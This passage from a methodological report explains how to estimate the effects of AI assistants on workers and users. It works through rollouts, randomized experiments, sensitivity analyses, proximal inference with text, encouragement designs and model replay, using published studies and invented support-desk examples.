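The before-and-after comparison makes the reduction in chat length look more than four times as large as it was, and the gain in ratings 2.6 times as large. Some of the gap may arise because the averages count every agent equally, while the experiment's estimates give more weight to agents who worked on more days. The most likely reason for the rest is that the agents would have improved anyway. All of them had less than a year of experience, and most had started only four or five months before the experiment.

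Adjusting for customers' messages would not remove this error. An agent may handle a message faster in the sixth month on the job than an identical one in the fifth, and the message contains no information about that difference.

Before-and-after comparisons are even less reliable for people picked because of their earlier results. Agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to get higher ratings in the next, with or without AI, because some of them were unlucky. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, those who got the assistant gained 0.80 points. Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised this group's ratings by 0.81 points, which implies that their ratings would not have risen without it. Their results table lists controls for each agent and each day, but none for how agents in the same fifth changed without the assistant. Part of the large benefit they report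 for weak agents, and of the harm they report for the best ones, may therefore be ratings returning to their usual levels. Their estimate of the overall effect of access does not have this problem.

The experiment also recorded when agents chose to use the assistant, and the choice depended much more on the agent than on the chat. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used it about twice as often as the highest-rated fifth. For any one agent, use varied by only about 2 percentage points between types of problem, and by less than 1 point between first and repeat contacts. Agents were 3 to 4 points more likely to use a suggestion if the AI had identified the problem correctly, but a customer's opening message may give little indication of whether it had. For this log, adjusting for which agent handled a chat would probably remove more confounding than adjusting for an embedding of the customer's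 message, although the message contains more detail than the broad problem types that Ni and colleagues compared.

### Comparing with agents who get the AI later

Researchers can use a gradual rollout to separate the AI's effect from ordinary improvement, because agents still waiting for the AI show how performance changes without it. In the rollout Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, 1,636 of the support agents got an AI assistant. The estimated benefit shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer.

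| Comparison | Difference in chats resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with AI (2.5) and agents who never got it (1.7) | +0.8 |
| Agents with AI (2.5) and the same group before they got it (2.0) | +0.5 |
| All agents, adjusting for month and location | +0.47 |
| All agents, also adjusting for who the agent is and how long they have worked there | +0.30 |

The first comparison is the most misleading because the agents who later got the AI were already resolving 0.3 more chats per hour than the others. The last row is the 15% gain mentioned earlier, which comes from a method called *difference-in-differences*:

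$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,\text{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the performance of agent $i$ in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that agent's usual level, $\delta_t$ is whatever made the month better or worse for everyone, $X_{it}$ is the agent's experience, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation, and $\beta$ is the effect of the AI.

Suppose one agent gets the AI in November and goes from 2.0 chats per hour in October to 2.6 in November. A colleague who won't get it until January goes from 1.7 to 1.9 in the same period. The colleague's gain of 0.2 can't come from the AI, so the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 chats per hour.

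This removes some confounding that text adjustment usually can't, even if the log contains no record of its source. An agent's lasting skill cancels out because the method compares each agent's work with their own earlier work. A busy tax season cancels out if it affects the waiting agents equally.

The method doesn't remove changes that affect only the agents who are about to get the AI. At this company, managers decided who got it and when. If they picked agents who had just begun to improve, the estimate would include that improvement in the AI's effect. Adjusting for text could help if the new users had also begun to receive easier questions, because customers' messages would show it. But the company assigned chats to whichever agents were available, so there was probably little of this to correct. The main estimate does not adjust for text.

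Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether managers had inflated the estimate by choosing strong agents to get access. They used the date when the first person on a team got access to predict when each team member would get it. This raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.55, so they found no sign that managers' choices had inflated it. But the change shows how much an estimate can depend on the method.

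The choice of control agents also affects the estimate. The standard calculation partly compares new users with people who already have the AI, which can make the estimate too low if their benefit is still growing. Suppose the AI adds 0.2 chats per hour in an agent's first month and 0.5 from the second month on. An agent who gets it in February gains 0.2 that month, while a colleague who got it in January gains another 0.3. Using the colleague as the control gives an effect of −0.1, although the AI helped both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried four newer methods designed to avoid this problem and got estimates between 0.22 and 0.58. All the estimates are positive, but the highest is more than twice the lowest.

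The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents, which could have served as a benchmark for the rollout, but the researchers could not find out which agents were in the control group. Instead, they compared the 22 agents who got the AI with all agents who didn't yet have it, and estimated a gain of 0.20 chats per hour. The 95% interval, about 0.04 to 0.37, includes the main estimate of 0.30. This is weak support for the rollout estimate, because replacing the randomized control group with other agents loses most of the benefit of the experiment.

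### When chance decides who waits

Another company gave its support agents an AI assistant in random order (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*). The first agents got it in January 2021, and all of them had it by the end of November. The calculation is much the same as for an ordinary rollout, but an analyst doesn't have to assume that the waiting agents resemble the new users, because random timing makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

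Zhang and Narayandas checked whether an agent's experience, workload, response time or type of shift predicted when the agent got the AI, and found no statistically significant relationship. Agents who worked only in chat got it an estimated 29 days earlier than those who also worked in other channels, but the confidence interval includes zero.

They found that the AI made agents respond faster and improved the tone of customers' messages. To avoid the problem with growing benefits, they repeated the analysis using a model fitted only to days before each agent had the AI. This model predicted how each agent would have performed without the AI, and the results were similar. Agents who later got the AI also showed no unusual trend in the 30 days before they got access.

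With random timing and no permanent control group, the study has no agents left for comparison once everyone has the AI. It therefore provides little evidence about effects that take longer to appear than the last agents had to wait for access.

### How much do earlier habits reveal about who uses an AI?

An analyst without a rollout or an experiment has to use earlier log data to predict who will use the AI. A randomized experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI built into office software, shows how incomplete such predictions can be. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Half got Copilot by lottery and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

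Among the workers who got Copilot, earlier logged activity in email, meetings and documents explained only 11.8% of the variation in how often they used it, while the firm they worked for explained 25.6%. Earlier activity, firm and the share of coworkers who had Copilot together explained 29.5%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that firms differed in their training or management, which the data do not record.

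The remaining 70% isn't necessarily confounding. If one firm ran a training session on Copilot and another didn't, the resulting difference in use might be harmless, or even helpful because it lets the analyst compare similar workers with different amounts of use. But some workers may have used Copilot more because they were overloaded or eager to reorganize their work, and those reasons could also affect the outcome. The experiment didn't record the content of anyone's work, so nobody can use its data to test whether emails or documents would have revealed such reasons.

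Access to Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. Dillon and colleagues estimate that using Copilot in at least half of the weeks reduced it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. Both figures rely on the lottery, but the second is correct only if the entire saving came from people who became regular users because they got a license. If occasional users also saved some time, 3.6 hours is too high. An analyst who estimated from a log that regular users saved 2.5 hours would therefore not know whether the log estimate or the benchmark was wrong.

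### When developers refuse to work without AI

Randomization prevents confounding among the cases that enter an experiment, but it can't correct for people keeping cases out. METR's experiments with open-source software developers show that such selection has become harder to avoid as AI tools have improved.

In METR's 2025 study, experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

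METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

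To see how withholding tasks affects the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. The AI shortens six of them to 9 hours and the other four to 4 hours. Over all ten tasks, it reduces the time from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the seven remaining tasks take 70 hours without AI and 58 with it, a saving of only 17%. The experiment would correctly estimate the effect on the tasks in it. With $S = 1$ for a submitted task, it estimates

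$$E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = 1\,]$$

which differs from the effect on all the developer's tasks if people decide what to submit based on how much AI would help.

Dropping tasks after the lottery causes a worse problem, because it makes the two groups differ. Some developers in the second experiment were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose that half of the tasks take 5 hours without AI and half take 15, for an average of 10, and that AI lowers the average to 7. If developers abandon 60% of the long tasks they have to do without AI, the average for those they finish without it falls to 7.9 hours. AI then appears to save 11% of the time instead of 30%, so the estimate is wrong even for the tasks that developers submitted.

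Both examples make AI look less useful than it is, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably higher than its estimates. But it also found that developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble reporting how long a task took, and this error could make the estimates too high or too low.

This experiment disproportionately lost the tasks on which people wanted AI, whereas transcripts contain those tasks and omit the ones people did without it. Even the most favorable end of METR's intervals, a 38% time saving, makes a developer only 1.6 times as fast. METR's transcript estimates for its own staff started at 2.1 times. The two studies covered different people and dates, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the bias in either one.

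If developers also wrote descriptions of the tasks they withheld, an analyst could compare these with descriptions of the submitted tasks, which could help show what kinds of task are missing. But if nobody submitted a certain kind of task, the experiment would still provide no evidence about AI's effect on it.

### Do randomized studies of programming give different answers?

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. They expressed each effect in standard deviations of the outcome to combine studies of task time with studies of code output. On average, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). They found no statistically significant difference between the effects in randomized and non-randomized studies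 (p = 0.20).

The analysis included only five non-randomized estimates, so it could easily have missed a large difference between the two kinds of study. They also took place in different settings. The result is therefore not evidence that non-randomized studies are accurate.

| Setting | Randomized estimates | Non-randomized estimates | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0 | 0.73 |
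| Company | 3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 1 | 4 | 0.01 |

Comparing all the randomized estimates with all the others therefore mostly means comparing short laboratory tasks with work on open-source projects. The setting confounds this comparison, just as ticket difficulty did at the support desk. A fair comparison would stay within one setting, but the only randomized estimate for open-source projects comes from METR's 2025 study. It measured how long tasks took, while the four non-randomized estimates are based on the number of commits (saved changes to the code).

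The setting did make a statistically significant difference and accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. A company that wants to know how AI affects its own developers might therefore learn more from a careful non-randomized study of their work than from a randomized laboratory study. However, the averages for companies and open-source projects are both too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

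Maier and colleagues judged six of the 16 estimates to have a lower risk of bias, and four of those six came from non-randomized studies. All seven laboratory estimates fell into the higher-risk group, even though the experiments randomized who used AI or in what order. The lower-risk estimates averaged 0.08 and the higher-risk ones 0.50, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers used separate checklists for randomized and non-randomized studies.

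### Heavy chatbot use and loneliness

The most direct attempt to combine conversation logs with an experiment is a study of wellbeing that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. It included an analysis of ChatGPT conversations and a trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot.

For the log analysis in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used language-model classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of, for example, loneliness or emotional dependence. Heavy users' conversations showed more of these signs. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode. They used the classifiers only to describe conversations, so they did not test whether adjusting for the classifiers' results would remove confounding.

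*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. The trial was randomized, but this result is not a randomized estimate, because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, close to that minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become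 lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness measured before the trial could not account for that.

The researchers did not randomize the amount of use, and every participant used a chatbot, so the trial provides no experimental estimate to compare with this association. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this. An experiment that randomly varied how long people could use the chatbot each day would give an experimental estimate of the effect of the amount of use.

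The trial did randomize voice and text, so the two studies can be roughly compared on that choice. Among participants with the same amount of daily use, those given a voice chatbot reported less emotional dependence than those given text. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. They also reported slightly less loneliness. In an early sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, however, most classifiers found emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones, which an analyst might have taken as evidence that voice makes people more attached to the chatbot. The likeliest explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, although signs in a conversation and answers to a questionnaire don't measure quite the same thing.

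Fang and colleagues adjusted even these trial figures for the time people spent with the chatbot, so the figures don't show the effect of random assignment alone. That time depended on the type of chatbot, averaging 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. If longer use does make people more dependent, the adjustment removes this harm from the estimated effect of voice and makes voice look better than it is. This is the same mistake as adjusting for text that the AI has changed. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would give the effect of being given a voice chatbot. Fang and colleagues also found that the apparent advantages of voice disappeared among people who used it a lot, but people again chose how much to use it, so that finding doesn't come from random assignment either.

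### A test that existing data would allow

Alibaba's data contain most of what someone would need to test text adjustment on a real AI deployment. They include the messages, a record of when agents used the assistant, and an experimental estimate of the effect of use. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Take only the chats handled by agents who had access to the assistant.
2. Represent the customer's messages from before the AI's first suggestion.
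3. Estimate how using the assistant affects the time it takes to identify the problem, adjusting for the agent's earlier performance, the number of open chats and the representation.
4. Average the effect over the chats in which agents used the assistant, and compare it with the experimental estimate.

The averaging in the last step matters because the control agents had no assistant. The experimental estimate therefore applies roughly to the chats in which agents with access chose to use the assistant, rather than to all chats.

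Identification time would be a better outcome for this test than customer ratings. Analyzing the experiment hour by hour, Ni and colleagues estimated that using the assistant in every chat raised ratings by 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.32. Text-adjusted estimates of 0.05 and 0.30 would both fall inside that interval, so the experiment couldn't show which was better. For identification time, the interval is a reduction of about 24% to 38%, which is narrow enough to expose a large error. Running the analysis with and without the representation would show how much the text contributes.

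## What can be done when the text misses some of the confounding?

If a test on data like Alibaba's showed a large error, or if nobody could run such a test, an organization would still have several options. Some require only the log, while others require older records, a second text about each case, or randomly assigning who uses which AI.

### How strong would the missing confounder have to be?

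A *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. It can't show whether such a confounder exists. Hait (2026), in *confoundvis*, a software package for these analyses, includes a simple formula for a confounder that is either present or absent:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\tau - \delta\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of treated and untreated cases that have the confounder, and $\delta$ is how much the confounder changes the chance of the outcome.

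At the invented support desk, hard tickets make up 71.4% of those handled with AI and 17.2% of the others, a difference of 54.2 points. Agents resolve hard tickets 40 points less often than easy ones, so this difference lowers the raw estimate by 40 × 0.542 = 21.7 points. Adding that back to the raw estimate of −16.7 points gives 5 points, which is the true effect.

The formula is more useful when the analyst doesn't know the shares. When the text reveals a ticket's difficulty only 80% of the time, the analyst's adjusted estimate is −10.5 points. The true effect would be zero if hard tickets were 10.5/0.40 = 26 points more common among tickets handled with AI than among similar-looking tickets handled without it. If agents say they turn to the AI mainly when stuck, a gap of that size is quite plausible, and the manager shouldn't cancel the contract yet. In this example the gap averages 39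 points, enough to turn −10.5 into +5.

An unrecorded confounder can also explain enough of an estimated effect that the rest is too small to matter. Hait analyzes 5,735 critically ill patients, among whom a heart catheter was associated with 6.3 more deaths per 100 within 30 days. If 40% of the patients with a catheter and 20% of the others had some unrecorded condition, that condition would have to raise the risk of death by 31.5 percentage points to explain the whole difference. An increase of 21.5 points would be enough to reduce the difference to 2 deaths per 100, a threshold Hait chose for illustration.

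Analysts who use double machine learning often report a *robustness value*, which is roughly the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. *Long Story Short* (2021) presents it as a counterpart to the standard error, for errors that come from leftover confounding instead of chance. Analysts can judge whether such a strong confounder is plausible by comparing it with the confounders they recorded, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from Booking.com, calls benchmarking.

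Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, checked such an analysis against an experiment. Microsoft had switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects from the users who could choose, adjusting for the characteristics of the computers and their users.

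For a general measure of performance, the estimate matched the experiment, but its robustness value was only 1.3% because the effect was so tiny that even weak confounding could have erased it. For the outcome that the feature was meant to change, the estimate was a reduction of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. Its robustness value was still 74.8%, because the effect was so large that an error of 11 percentage points left it far from zero.

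Benchmarking did not reveal the error either. Young and Dillon calculated that a hidden confounder as strong as the amount of computer use, the strongest recorded confounder for general performance, would have changed the second estimate by only about 1 point. They therefore recommend also testing the estimate against other values, such as the cost of the treatment. For example, a company could calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to push the benefit below the price of its AI licenses.

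### Outcomes the AI could not have changed

A *negative control* is an outcome that the missing confounders could have affected but the AI could not. If the analyst's method finds an "effect" on such an outcome, something other than the AI must have caused it.

Suppose an analysis that adjusts for customers' messages finds that agents who use the AI resolve 6 percentage points more of their tickets than agents who don't. The analyst repeats the analysis for the same two groups with tickets from the month before the AI arrived and finds a difference of 4 points. Nobody had the AI then, so the 4 points must come from confounding or chance. If the confounding stayed the same, the AI's effect is about 2 points. Subtracting the earlier difference uses the same logic as comparing agents who have the AI with those still waiting for it in a staggered rollout. Imbens and Xu's check with earnings from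 before the job training program was also a negative control.

A difference of zero is less informative, because the control outcome may not depend on the confounders that are missing. Agents' earlier results can reveal lasting differences in skill, but not a current tendency to use the AI after difficult phone calls. To detect confounding that varies from ticket to ticket, the analyst needs a control outcome measured on each ticket, such as how long it waited before an agent opened it, and few such outcomes depend on all the relevant confounders. The analyst also can't adjust for the control outcome and still use it as a check, because adjusting for last month's resolution rate, for example, removes any difference in that rate even if other confounders are missing.

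### Two imperfect readings of the same confounder

*Proximal causal inference* can correct for a missing confounder if the analyst has two imperfect measurements of it. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, get these measurements from two separate texts.

Suppose the support desk's log contains an automatic error report as well as the customer's message. Each correctly indicates a ticket's difficulty 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table divides the tickets by AI use and by how hard they look from the message.

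| AI | Message looks | Tickets | Error report looks hard | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | 264 | 74.5% | 58.6% |
| Yes | Easy | 156 | 43.1% | 79.6% |
| No | Hard | 176 | 47.3% | 71.8% |
| No | Easy | 404 | 23.0% | 88.0% |

Among tickets handled with AI, the share with hard-looking error reports is about 31 percentage points lower when the message looks easy, and the share that agents resolve is 21 points higher. Among tickets handled without AI, the differences are 24 and 16 points. In both groups, the resolved share is higher by about two thirds of a point for each point by which the share with hard-looking reports is lower.

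The analyst can use this rate to compare the two middle rows without knowing how accurate either text is. The share of hard-looking reports is 4.2 points higher among the tickets without AI, which corresponds to a resolution rate 2.8 points lower. Had these tickets been as easy as those in the row above, agents would have resolved 71.8 + 2.8 = 74.6% of them. With AI the figure is 79.6%, so the estimated effect is 5 points, which matches the true value. Adjusting for the message alone gave −10.5.

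Let $U$ be the missing confounder, $C$ the recorded ones, $V_1$ the reading from the error report and $V_2$ the reading from the message. The method requires that:

- $V_1 \perp V_2 \mid U, C$: the two readings are related only through the confounders.
- $V_1 \perp T \mid U, C$: the first reading has no other connection to the treatment.
- $V_2 \perp Y \mid T, U, C$: the second reading has no other connection to the outcome.
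- Both readings contain enough information about $U$. If $U$ is a yes/no variable, as Chen and colleagues assume, it is enough that each reading helps predict it.

The average outcome under treatment $t$ is then

$$E[Y(t)] = \sum_{v,c} h(t,v,c)\,P(V_1=v, C=c)$$

where the function $h$ solves $E[Y \mid T=t, V_2, C] = \sum_v h(t,v,C)\,P(V_1=v \mid T=t, V_2, C)$. In the example, $h$ falls by two thirds when the error report looks hard instead of easy.

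Nobody can test the first three conditions directly, because they involve the unrecorded $U$. Chen and colleagues instead propose using the odds ratio between the two readings, among cases with the same recorded confounders, as a warning sign. The analyst should stop unless the ratio's 95% interval lies entirely between 1 and some upper limit. If the interval extends to 1 or below, the readings may contain too little information about $U$, and if it extends to the upper limit or above, the texts may have something else in common.

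The researchers tried this on real hospital notes and diagnoses, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Two open language models, Flan-T5 and OLMo, each read a different kind of note and judged whether the patient had a certain condition. With an upper limit of 2, two of the reported combinations passed, and both gave estimates with little bias: heart-scan and radiology notes for coronary artery disease, and heart-scan and nursing notes for heart failure. The combination of radiology and nursing notes failed, and the researchers found that some pairs of notes reflected another illness, such as lung cancer, that the analysis had left out. Using Flan-T5 to read both notes gave larger errors, possibly because it made similar guesses whatever the notes contained.

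The upper limit is hard to choose. Accurate readings often agree, which raises their odds ratio. The two readings at the support desk have an odds ratio of 4.4, so a limit of 2 would reject them even though they meet every condition. Chen and colleagues leave the limit to the analyst, so the analyst needs some idea of how accurate the readings are. Two poor readings that share some of their mistakes could also pass.

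Taking both readings from one text breaks the first condition. In a fully simulated test with a true effect of 1.3, estimates from separate texts were 1.30 and 1.34, while those from a single text were 1.43 and 1.41, and their intervals missed the true value. Splitting a support transcript in two may not solve this, because a customer who wrongly blames a software update in the first message will probably blame it again in the third. If both readings always made the same mistakes, the second would add no information, and the estimate would again be roughly −10.5 points. The later part may also respond to something the AI wrote, which breaks the second condition.

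Even a customer's first message can be unsuitable. $V_2$ is allowed to influence the choice of treatment and $V_1$ is allowed to influence the outcome, but neither is allowed to influence both. A first message can influence both, because the agent reads it before deciding whether to use the AI, and a clear message can make the problem easier to solve. Two texts that the agent never saw, such as the error report and an account manager's earlier notes, would be safer.

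### Encouraging a random group to use the AI

An organization that can't find such texts can let chance influence who uses the AI, without forcing or forbidding anyone. It might show a random half of its agents a reminder that the assistant is available. Comparing the two halves identifies the effect of the reminder. To get the effect of using the AI, the analyst divides by the change in use, as Ni and colleagues did with access. With $G=1$ for agents who see the reminder,

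$$\tau_{\text{use}} = \frac{E[Y \mid G=1] - E[Y \mid G=0]}{E[T \mid G=1] - E[T \mid G=0]}$$

If the reminder raises AI use from 30% to 50% of tickets and the resolution rate by 1 point, the effect of using the AI is 1/0.20 = 5 points. As with access, this result applies only to tickets where the reminder changed the agent's decision. It also depends on two assumptions: the reminder never stops an agent from using the AI when they otherwise would have, and it affects resolution only through AI use. The second assumption would fail if the reminder also told agents to check the customer's history.

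*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* includes a court case study with the same distinction. In Washington, 1,003 drug defendants were randomly assigned to judges, some of whom tended to give longer sentences. The random assignment identifies the effect of getting one judge instead of another on the chance of a new arrest. It identifies the effect of the sentence only if judges influence new arrests only through their sentences.

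The main drawback of encouragement is lower precision. Dividing by 0.20 makes the standard error five times as large, so the support desk would need about 25 times as many tickets to match the precision of an experiment in which it directly chose which tickets get the AI.

### Randomizing the model on a few requests

To compare several models, researchers can let everyone keep an AI, and they need to randomly assign the model for only a small number of requests. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines such an experiment with ordinary logs, in which users picked their own models, and with *replay*, which means running each model on saved prompts to see what it would have written.

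Suppose a quarter of users prefer short answers, scoring them 0.9 and long ones 0.5, while the rest score short answers 0.5 and long ones 0.9. In replay, model A gives short answers 70% of the time and model B 30%. If everyone who prefers short answers picks A and everyone else picks B, both models average 0.78 in the log. In an experiment that assigns models at random, short answers average 0.6 and long ones 0.8. Applying those averages to the replayed answers gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74 for B, so B is better for users as a whole.

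In general, let $X$ be the prompt and its context, $T$ the model, $M$ its output and $Y$ the score. The expected score of model $t$ on context $x$ is

$$q(x,t) = E_{M \sim p(\cdot \mid x,t)}\big[r(x,M)\big], \qquad r(x,m) = E[Y \mid X=x, M=m, \text{experiment}]$$

where $p(\cdot \mid x,t)$ is the distribution of outputs from replay. Averaging $q(x,t)$ over contexts gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove this under five assumptions:

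1. Chance assigns the models in the experiment.
2. Replay produces the same distribution of outputs as real use, and the experiment covers outputs of the same kind. The log must therefore save everything that affects a reply, including retrieved documents.
3. The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and users with the same hidden traits would score the same output alike in both.
4. Given the context and the model, users' hidden traits do not affect the output.
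5. The experiment's contexts come from the population that the organization wants to know about.

They also assume that the model affects the score only through its output. This fails if users respond to a model's name or speed.

The formula does not include the log, so the log's confounding cannot, in principle, invalidate the comparison. The analyst uses the log only to reduce random error, for example by fitting the scoring rule to both the log and the experiment, and giving the log less weight if it predicts the experiment badly. A plain experiment would also identify each model's average score. But replay also helps predict which model is best for a particular prompt, because every scored output helps to judge similar outputs from other models.

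Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log, with 20 systems' summaries of 48 news articles as data. A language model had judged the summaries, and the researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling these judged summaries, with simulated types of user. The table shows *regret*, the average loss in score from not recommending the best system for an article.

| Cases in the log | Cases in the experiment | Experiment only | Log only | Both |
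|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when the experiment had only 20 cases, but with 200 cases the experiment alone did slightly better. These differences are small. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its two results for 20 cases, 0.0170 and 0.0140, probably differ by chance. Most of the other gaps are no larger. The log alone did nearly as well as the combination, so the simulated confounding evidently did little harm to the recommendations. This makes the simulation a weak test of whether the design removes confounding.

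A second test used software fixes by coding agents, with 2,000 log cases and 100 experimental ones. The best method depended on how the fixes were scored. When the score counted only features such as a fix's size and focus, the best method learned a compact description of each fix from the log and learned the scores from the experiment. That method's regret was about 0.04 higher than that of methods that used the log's outcomes directly when the score gave full weight to whether the fix worked, because the compact description contained little information about success. For most scoring rules, the two best methods were nearly tied.

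Conversations with several turns break the fourth assumption. An impatient user may answer the first reply with "just give me the command", and the model's second reply will then be short. The user's impatience has changed the output, even though the first prompt and the model were the same. Replay can't solve this, because another model's first reply might have prompted a different answer from the user, who is no longer there to give it. An analyst could still randomize the model for a single reply, much as Fresh and Shin suggest, and treat the conversation so far as the context. A chatbot with memory of earlier sessions can break the assumption even on the first turn, unless the log includes the contents of that memory.

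### Holding the AI back from a random group

A *holdout* is a random group that goes without the AI after everyone else has it. Comparing this group with everyone else identifies the effect of access, even when the text misses some of the confounding. Unlike the comparisons in a staggered rollout, this one can continue long enough to reveal slow effects on skill or wellbeing.

The group without AI access can be small. If the support desk blocked the AI on a random 5% of 100,000 tickets, it could estimate the effect of access to within about 1.2 points. Blocking it for 5% of agents instead would give a less precise estimate, because tickets handled by the same agent tend to have similar results. But it could show how the AI changes agents' skills over time, which blocking single tickets can't.

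Holdouts require more of people than the other options do. Some people may refuse to take part, as some developers did in METR's second experiment. Others may switch to another chatbot, in which case the holdout measures the effect of the company's AI compared with whatever they used instead.

### What text can add to an experiment

Text is still useful once chance decides who gets the AI. Some tickets are harder than others, and by luck one group may get more of the hard ones. Predicting each ticket's outcome from its text and subtracting the prediction removes some of this noise. If each case has probability $p$ of treatment, the estimate in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* is

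$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\frac{T_i\,(Y_i - \hat m_i)}{p} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,(Y_i - \hat m_i)}{1-p}\right]$$

where $\hat m_i$ is a prediction based on case $i$'s characteristics and on models fitted without that case. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, as long as $\hat m_i$ doesn't depend on whether case $i$ got the treatment. A bad prediction then has the same average influence on both groups and cancels out.

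In the support desk's log, adjusting for text that reveals difficulty 80% of the time gave a badly misleading estimate. In an experiment that used the AI on a random half of tickets, the same adjustment would do no harm and would improve precision as much as adding about 8% more tickets. If the text always revealed difficulty, adjusting for it would improve precision as much as adding about 27% more tickets.

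The researchers tried this on the experiment mentioned earlier, which gave free access to scientific papers. Asking a language model to predict each outcome separately had worked badly in the court data, where it predicted that no defendant would be arrested again. The researchers therefore showed GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of two papers at a time and asked which would get more citations and which was better on ten qualities, such as writing and the impact of its results. They turned each paper's number of wins into scores and added these to the ordinary variables. For the five journals studied, precision improved as much as it would have with between 8% and 47% more papers.

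The other two case studies had no text, so the model could contribute only general knowledge. This made no real difference in the study of defendants. In a trial of an algebra course, which already had students' earlier test scores, it helped about as much as having 3% more data.

The guarantee fails if the model's scores depend on the treatment. GPT-4o mini might have learned during training how often these papers, published in 2007, were cited. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the gains, partly because the scores for the ten qualities improved precision more than the direct prediction of citations, which should have benefited most from such knowledge. In a new experiment on an AI assistant, the outcomes can't be in the model's training data, but the analyst still has to compute the scores from text written before the treatment was randomly assigned.
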